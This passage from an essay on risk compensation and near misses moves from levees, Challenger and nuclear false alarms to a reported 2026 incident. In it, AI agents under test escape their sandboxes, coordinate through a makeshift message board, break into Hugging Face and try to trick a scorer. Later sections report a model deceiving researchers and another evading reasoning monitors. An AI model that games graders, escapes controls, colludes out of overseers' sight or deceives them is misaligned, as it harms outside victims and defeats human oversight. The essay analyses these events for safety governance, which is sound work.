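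The difference comes mostly from how much people have built. If a flood destroys 70 percent of what is on the flood plain, a full plain loses 70 percent of its capacity, while a plain that is one-fifth full loses only 14 percent. Five of the smaller losses would equal the larger one. The model therefore shows that levees can make disasters rarer and larger without necessarily increasing the total damage. In the 2013 version, the town with cheap levees grew the most in the long run if the levees decayed slowly.

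A town can reasonably accept a rare large flood in place of many small ones if it can recover from the large one. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of historical disasters that found recovery takes far longer once losses pass about 60 percent.

The model assumes that people forget floods, so it can't show that they do. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an educated hypothesis and warn against using it to predict what will happen in a particular place. They have some evidence for the assumption. In interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90 percent named an earlier flood as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and 5 percent mentioned official information.

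### Building and insurance behind levees

According to Georgic and Klaiber's *A Flood of Construction* (2022), new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50 percent compared with areas that had no levee. The effect shrank over the following decades but didn't disappear quickly.

In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues compare thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the land behind it than in the surrounding area. In some counties, however, growth was slower after the levee than before. The national pattern also seems to have reversed over time, and Ding and colleagues suggest that laws and regulations on floodplain building may be the reason.

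The wider literature is less one-sided than it looks. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and similar responses to other protections. They counted 39 with conclusive evidence of the effect and three that found it absent or reduced. But 24 of the 56 measured only the number of people or buildings in the protected area. Fusinato and colleagues argue that this can't confirm the effect, because residents may also have become better prepared. Researchers may also be more likely to study towns where the effect seems obvious.

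Even when building increases, the levee may do more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a small flood, which reduces every house's value by 5 percent, and a 1 percent chance of a large flood, which reduces it by 40 percent. A levee stops only the small floods.

| Situation | Expected loss per year, in whole houses | Loss in a large flood, in whole houses |
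|---|---|---|
| No levee, 1,000 houses | 9 | 400 |
| Levee, 1,000 houses | 4 | 400 |
| Levee, 1,500 houses | 6 | 600 |

The levee would have saved five houses a year, but the extra building cancels two of those, an offset of 40 percent. The offset would be complete only if the total number of houses reached 2,250. Yet the worst flood is already 50 percent worse. A partial offset on average can therefore accompany a larger disaster, and anyone worried about an event they couldn't recover from should care more about the last column.

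People behind new levees also buy less flood insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, studied 165 American levees and found a 20 percent fall after construction. Insurance prices and legal requirements don't change until the government certifies a levee, which may never happen, so households were apparently responding to the levee itself. Certification had no further effect. Buying less insurance is reasonable when a house floods less often, but homeowners also tend to misunderstand how much risk remains.

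A flood has the opposite effect on insurance, but only temporarily. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of policies in flooded American communities rose by about 9 percent in the following year, then returned to normal over roughly a decade. In communities that stayed dry but watched the same local television, the increase was about a third as large. People therefore learn something from floods elsewhere, but much less than from their own. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that the typical household that took out a new policy between 2001 and 2009 kept it for only two to four years, though some of these households had presumably moved.

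People can learn from a flood while they still remember it. The Meuse flooded to a similar height in 1993 and 1995, and the second flood did much less damage. A town that goes 90 years between floods is in a much worse position, because few residents will remember the last one.

### Challenger

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but on several flights it did and burned away part of the rubber. The Shuttle landed safely each time.

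NASA's engineers recorded this damage openly. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), people came to treat each safe return as confirmation that the design was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks the safety rules comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. In her account, the managers were experienced and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

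On one flight, the gas burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers hadn't meant the rings to burn at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is already wrong with it.

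On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and no earlier flight had launched with a booster joint colder than 53°F (12°C). The launch had already been postponed several times. Managers overruled the engineers, who in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA was supposed to prove that it was safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

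A record of 24 safe flights is weak evidence of safety, since at 95 percent confidence it rules out only a hazard above about 12 percent per flight. The condition of the rings was far more informative. The commission found damage on all four flights whose joints had been at 63°F or colder, and on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be well under 1 percent. This pattern wasn't visible in the engineers' charts because they left out the undamaged flights.

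Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used data from the earlier flights to estimate the danger. They put the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The exact figure for 31°F is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch, but they could have made the estimate before any Shuttle was lost.

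Challenger shows how badly people can read the indirect feedback that would have to correct risk compensation. Like disaster myopia among bankers, it isn't risk compensation in the strict sense, because nothing had become safer.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the joint, and the O-rings didn't cause another disaster. But NASA apparently learned much less about near misses than about O-rings. Pieces of insulating foam had been falling off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the craft for years. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 another piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, and seven more people died when the craft broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February.

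### What people learn from near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations make decisions, tested this with NASA staff, space contractors and students. Participants judged a project manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went well, and in another a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

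In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable dust storm. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Although everyone had read the same probability of damage, this group chose to drive more often than the others, apparently because they knew the odds but still felt safer.

How a person records a near miss makes a large difference. Suppose a joint is equally likely to be sound or weak, with these chances on each flight:

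| Result of a flight | Sound joint | Weak joint |
|---|---|---|
| Returns undamaged | 95% | 50% |
| Returns damaged | 5% | 45% |
| Destroyed | 0% | 5% |

After one damaged return, the probability that the joint is weak should rise from 50 percent to 45 ÷ (45 + 5), or 90 percent. Someone who records only "returned safely" will compare the chance of a safe return if the joint is weak (95 percent) with the chance if it is sound (100 percent), and conclude that the probability of a weak joint has fallen to 49 percent.

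Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later ran experiments that asked people about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that almost happened, for instance because the storm had done serious damage close by, and took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened. The Amsterdam lenders of 1772 fit this pattern, since the ones who became stricter were those who had nearly lost their own money.

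Airlines seem to behave in the same way. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The carriers did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger, although they might have learned just as much from those. This is better evidence than the experiments because the airlines had professional safety staff and a great deal to lose.

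### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

There have been no nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states to study, but there have been many accidents with the weapons. None of the 32 serious accidents that the US Defense Department has listed between 1950 and 1980 caused a nuclear explosion, though they included crashes of bombers carrying nuclear bombs.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether this record was due to good management or good luck. One school of thought held that organisations could run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, built in backups and learned from mistakes. Another, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that serious accidents were inevitable in very complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a strong case for the first school, because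 the stakes were so high and no accidental war had occurred. After studying the military's records, he largely sided with the second.

Several of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba after mistaking a test tape and a passing satellite for an attack.

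Backups sometimes created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the bomber had hit the base and one of the bombs had exploded, the radar would have gone silent and there would have been no crew in the air to report why. Commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

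The military did learn from some of these events, but often narrowly. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, which showed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force then built a separate centre for tests. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Building the centre was sensible, but like Brady's higher wall, it protected mainly against a repeat of what had already happened.

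Sagan also found that organisations had reasons not to learn. Officers who reported a dangerous mistake could damage their careers, commanders wanted to protect their service's reputation, and secrecy kept other units and the public from hearing about it. Some officials treated a false alarm that people had caught in time as proof that the system worked. That is partly fair, because the system is meant to catch false alarms, but NASA officials reasoned the same way about a ring that had burned only a third of the way through.

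### After the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis changed how governments acted. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Later agreements covered accidents with nuclear weapons and dangerous encounters between warships.

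So leaders can learn from a nuclear war that didn't happen. The near miss in the Cuban missile crisis was very hard to mistake for a success, because they had spent 13 days expecting that they might have to fight. It was also much more public than the false alarms.

It is less clear how much American and Soviet leaders learned from the Cuban missile crisis. Some precautions predate it, such as Kennedy's order in June 1962 to put electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The direct line between Washington and Moscow was cheap and required neither side to give up any weapons. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it passed 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet one grew from about 3,000 at the time of the crisis to around 40,000 in the 1980s. Soviet leaders seem to have concluded, in part, that they had lost because they had too few missiles and needed to build more.

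Both sides also learned from an incomplete account of what had happened. Most Americans found out only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. If American leaders had known this in 1962, they would have had even more reason to be frightened.

The end of airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, is a clearer case. The United States cut these flights after an embarrassing accident in 1966, when a bomber dropped four hydrogen bombs around the Spanish village of Palomares, and ended them after another, the Thule crash, two years later. By then long-range missiles had made the flights less useful, so the United States gave up less by stopping them than it would have in 1962.

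### Safer from a big war, readier for a small one

Nuclear weapons may also have produced risk compensation between states. In his stability–instability argument of 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder reasoned that if neither side can win a nuclear war, and both know it, each can start a smaller conflict with less fear that it will turn nuclear. Safety from all-out war is like the seat belt, and border clashes, raids and proxy wars are like faster driving.

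India and Pakistan are the usual example. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, they exchanged air and missile strikes for four days before agreeing to stop. As Snyder would have expected, neither conflict became a nuclear war.

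The political scientist Paul Kapur argues instead that Pakistan was bold at Kargil because a small conflict could turn nuclear. That danger deterred India, which had the stronger army, from hitting back with full force, and it drew in other countries to stop the fighting. On this view, Pakistan was using the danger rather than relaxing because it had gone away. Both accounts predict more small conflicts, but only Snyder's is risk compensation.

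The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Using data from 1885 to 2000, Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a full war with each other but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the stability–instability argument predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the evidence in 2015. They pointed out that the earlier results implied nuclear weapons made war some 2.7 million times less likely, which is hard to believe. Using methods better suited to rare events, they found no significant difference in either full wars or smaller conflicts. Very few pairs of states both have nuclear weapons, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

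Even if Snyder is right, the offset may be small. Suppose two states have one border clash per decade, with a 1 percent chance that it becomes a nuclear war, and stable deterrence lowers that chance to 0.1 percent. If they then have three clashes per decade, the risk of nuclear war is about 0.3 percent per decade instead of 0.1 percent, so the extra clashes offset about 22 percent of the gain. It would take ten clashes per decade to cancel the gain. Soldiers and civilians still die in the extra clashes, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's account of safer cars.

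The 0.1 percent in this example is an assumption, and nobody can check the real figure against a count of nuclear wars. Two governments that believed the figure was 0.1 percent when it was 1 percent would triple their risk, to about 3 percent per decade, while thinking they had reduced it.

### When warnings were enough

Indirect feedback most clearly prompted change without a disaster after the missile crisis and the airlines' more frightening incidents. In both cases, the people who could make changes saw the event as a near-disaster and had something specific they could do about it. At NASA, by contrast, the engineers most worried about the O-rings couldn't stop the launch. Barkett and colleagues, who argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, point to a similar problem in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where important safety information never reached the people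 with the authority to act on it.

How difficult a change was also mattered. After a scare, it is easy to accept a telephone line or a redesigned procedure, but hard to give up thousands of warheads or move a town off a flood plain. The missile crisis led to many of the easier changes and few of the difficult ones.

Judging by flood insurance, fear also fades within about ten years. The direct line between Washington and Moscow outlasted the people who set it up. Building rules may also have had a lasting effect on American flood plains, if they are what weakened the levee effect, because they still apply to residents who have never seen a flood. A warning seems to do lasting good mainly when people turn it into a rule, a treaty or equipment while they are still frightened.

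Historians can study only disasters and escapes that left survivors. Survival can still be evidence about the risk, as the supervolcano calculation showed, but these cases provide limited evidence about warnings. Brady, NASA and the governments of 1962 all had a chance to do better next time. Barkett and colleagues also chose their cases because each had ended in a well-documented disaster, so we can learn from them how an organisation drifts towards an accident, but not how often such drift ends in one. Even from a complete history of near misses, we could learn only how people respond to the warnings they get, not how often a final catastrophe gives any warning.

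## How companies and governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) The damage was limited and nobody permanently lost control of AI, so any lessons for companies and governments came from indirect feedback. Their responses over the next five months are some of the best evidence so far of how AI developers behave when their systems start to look more dangerous or safer.

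### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles, to test how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the puzzles had never been solved by any of its models, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. But they found flaws in a shared service, turned it into a message board and used it to reach the internet. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

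METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with another safety group, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every puzzle, but they worried that the automatic scorer would reject the resulting answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noticed that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

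OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The agents ran without most of the protections on the versions that customers use, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often those versions would do the same.

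In late May a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. But the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July, but its staff didn't connect the two until the next day. As with the Shuttle's O-rings, people inside the organisation had useful information weeks earlier, but it didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests.

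### From July to December

The main steps after the break-in were these:

- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in and announced strict new controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".
- 7 August: OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had slowed one of its own models for this reason before.
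- 18 August: In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also extended its monitoring.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its full account, and METR and Redwood published theirs.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large run.
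- 1 September: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and argued that its safeguards were now good enough for release.
- 3 September: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its president called it a "generational leap", as Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.
- 28 September: OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.
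- 16 October: By this date OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to a Fortune report that month.
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.
- 17 November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with lower prices and stricter limits on hacking, as described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

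OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face. It uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. After the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI thinks this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company also now tests a model's alignment before letting its own staff use it, and can block the model if it fails, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

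These changes were substantial, but they didn't stop OpenAI for long. Forty-four days after disclosing the break-in, it released the most capable model it had sold. During the August pause, it continued with smaller training runs and its products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the incident at $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company its size, though the delays presumably cost more.

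Government responses were mostly proposals. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called on the White House to extend its existing oversight of AI to powerful models that companies use only internally, which included one of the models in the attack. It also called for requiring companies to report serious incidents, as a bill in Congress would, and for more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing advanced AI. That center gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million.

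The reporting bill was introduced on 25 June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with officials approving customers one at a time. So some of what looks like a response to the break-in had begun before it happened.

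### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment it had made in the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) explains that the levels proved hard to recognise. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

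Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, says that security that could keep the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public, nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

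Competition was also part of Anthropic's reasoning. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (repeated in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

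That may well be true, but every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't influence anyone else. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can get its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI's pause in August was too short and too partial to test this. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need one if Anthropic followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies signed a letter about "pacing" the most advanced AI, and neither stopped building it.

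Anthropic did not justify its February decision by saying that AI had become safer. The decision may have increased the risk, but it isn't risk compensation. It looks much more like the behavior of the racing firms in the economic models. Anthropic's position in August is closer to risk compensation, because it gave its safeguards as a reason to carry on. But it already thought pausing alone was pointless, so it might have carried on with weaker safeguards too.

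### What would count as compensation here

Slowing down after a scare is the reverse of risk compensation. OpenAI in August was like the Swedish drivers who took extra care when they thought the roads had become dangerous. Such a slowdown doesn't offset any safety gain, but it bears on the objection by a reader of Trammell's essay that AI developers had no caution to lose. In August and September 2026, OpenAI held back two models, citing danger. If that explanation is true, at least one leading developer now has some caution to lose.

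The break-in itself may have involved risk compensation, with OpenAI's trust in one safeguard leading it to do without others. OpenAI switched off the protections it gives customers because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and it couldn't measure that with a model that refused to attack anything. It was willing to do this because it had tested the sandbox and thought the agents couldn't get out. It very probably wouldn't have run the same agents on the open internet.

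OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the standard instructions and software that customers get. The test ran without these, so the sandbox might have had to stop 99 out of 100 attempts just to leave outsiders as safe as they would have been with the standard setup and no sandbox. The agents got out repeatedly. OpenAI did learn what its models could do, though not in the way it had planned.

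The release of Astra is another candidate. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the company gave its progress on safeguards as grounds for releasing one. Take its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of requests for help with hacking, and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent. Astra is also a much better hacker. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each successful jailbreak does three times as much harm with Astra:

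Sol: 41 × 1 = 41

Astra, if no better at hacking than Sol: 8.5 × 1 = 8.5

Astra as it is: 8.5 × 3 = 25.5

Harm falls by 15.5 units instead of 32.5, an offset of 52 percent. The offset would reach 100 percent if each successful jailbreak did about 4.8 times as much harm, but nobody has measured the real multiple. The extra harm counts as compensation only if OpenAI would otherwise have withheld Astra or released it later. Its rules suggest that it would have, but OpenAI was already rewriting them.

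OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat the July attack by giving them the hardest ExploitGym puzzles and a chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI modelled the test on the July attack and warns that future incidents may not resemble it. Much of the new monitoring depends on the models' written reasoning, which has become less reliable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has more control over what appears in that reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to make it try. Astra may well be both better behaved than Sol and harder to check.

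The best evidence that safety results affect releases comes from the next two versions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Fifty days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

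If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of poor alignment results and released GPT-6.2 because its results were better, then better alignment does lead OpenAI to release powerful models it would otherwise have withheld. This doesn't necessarily make the public worse off. Releasing only the models that pass alignment tests can easily leave people safer than releasing every model, and how much safer depends on how good the tests are.

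### Lawsuits, publicity and competition

Danger, legal risk and bad publicity were all reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. California's lawsuit came too late to have caused the August pause or the decision on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's lawyers could surely see that somebody might sue. Publicity was a problem from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from others in the industry, and OpenAI promised a technical report on the break-in amid those demands.

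Some people thought OpenAI was enjoying the attention. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A story about models capable enough to escape containment does advertise them, but a desire for publicity seems unlikely to explain weeks of delayed training or a cancelled October release.

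OpenAI also had to think about its staff, computing power and investors. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a joint pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at about the same time OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to avoid another break-in and also to have an impressive new model.

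OpenAI attributes the August slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's test results. These came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the dates how OpenAI would have responded to either one alone.

Competition could have produced every bold step on the list without any risk compensation. OpenAI might have released Astra in September because Anthropic and Google were about to release something, and called its safeguards sufficient because it had to say something about them. The evidence covers one company's choices over five months, mostly as the company described them, and that isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Doing so would take several decisions about equally capable models with different safety results, or a record of what executives said to one another before they decided.

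### Do safe releases lower the bar?

Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI that companies release without catastrophe lowers the implicit standard for the next, so it gets harder to argue for strict rules just as the systems become more capable. They call this false assurance from prior success and identify it as one cause of the normalization of deviance, which Vaughan described at NASA.

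Small relaxations of a safety standard can add up. Suppose a company's first release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and after each safe release the company accepts a risk 20 percent higher for the next one. No single increase looks reckless, but the twentieth release has a 3.2 percent risk, about 32 times that of the first. The company still has an 83 percent chance of getting through all 20 releases without a catastrophe.

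A short record of safe releases is valid but weak evidence of safety, and the mistake is to relax precautions more than that record justifies. Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

They also see other causes in AI companies. Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release. Large organisations divide up their work in ways that keep safety information from decision-makers. And the companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a lot of the official safety work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

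The Hugging Face incident fits the point about information very well, since one team had seen the message board in May and the people who handled the July outage hadn't heard of it. It fits the point about a falling standard less well. OpenAI deliberately ran the test without its usual protections to measure its models' full ability, and nothing in its account suggests that its rules had once forbidden this. One OpenAI employee told TIME, in a remark CNAS quotes, that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which hints at normalization. But staff at a company that runs huge numbers of tests would see odd behaviour even if its standards were rising.

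Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy with NASA and Boeing. An engineer could take an O-ring out of a booster and measure how much had burned away, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. AI companies also employ many people who worry about this kind of drift, more so than NASA and Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness won't help if the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to check. They also concede that all their evidence about AI, including safety researchers leaving and companies rewriting their safety policies, is consistent with companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

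One proposed test of whether companies are learning or drifting looks at when their safety rules change. Learning companies should revise their rules when new safety information arrives, while drifting companies should loosen them when competition increases. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February, citing both ambiguous test results and a lack of action by others. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August, straight after an accident. Two changes at two companies prove very little. Comparing all their revisions since 2023 with the dates of accidents and rival releases would be much more informative than further debate about Challenger. Both companies publish their policies, so anyone could code the revisions and make this comparison.

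### The dispute over warning shots

People who expect warning shots to help can cite several developments from 2026. OpenAI now monitors work that it didn't monitor in June and has clearer rules about who can stop a training run. Before July, people worried about AI agents escaping from a test had to describe a hypothetical case, but they can now cite a real incident, with dates and about 1,300 transcripts that outside investigators have read. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for next time. Researchers at CNAS think Washington can still learn from the incident "while the warning shots are still just warnings".

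Others doubt that people will draw the right lesson. Within days of the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. People can also draw a lesson that is true but too narrow. The test was badly protected, and OpenAI found that the protections on its public models would probably have prevented the attack. But a reader who blames only the test setup might overlook that the agents' persistence and readiness to cheat came from training, so the next failure may occur somewhere else.

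How much outsiders learn also depends on what the company lets them see. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, and Greenblatt thinks OpenAI set an excellent precedent by releasing transcripts. But their agreement let them study only the agents' behaviour, and almost entirely over seven days. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. A commenter on the online post of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such narrow terms, and wanted investigators to have the same access as air crash investigators. METR has since asked companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

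The public heard about this incident partly because it had an outside victim. Greenblatt points out, in comments reported by CNAS, that companies are under much less pressure to disclose what happens on their own systems, so the known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg". If the agents had stopped at OpenAI's own network, people outside the company might have had no warning. OpenAI's later reports on its agents' misbehaviour help, but the company decides what to include.

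Perhaps the most serious objection is that the warning may not come before the catastrophe. The company described earlier has a hazard that rises by 20 percent with each release. If a serious but survivable incident is ten times as likely as a catastrophe on every release, the company has an 87 percent chance of at least one such incident in 20 releases. If the two are equally likely, the chance is only 17 percent. We know from July that survivable incidents happen with today's models. We don't know the ratio for models that could take over, and such a model might wait until it could succeed. This is the worry behind the "first critical try". Barkett and colleagues add that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too confusing for investigators to explain.

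Events in 2025 and early 2026 suggest that leaders don't have to wait for a warning shot before acting. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It acted on test results, not in response to an attack, and says it has adopted the safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases. Before the break-in, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI slowed Astra because of what Astra could do in tests, although it might have been less worried by those tests if other models hadn't just broken into a real company.

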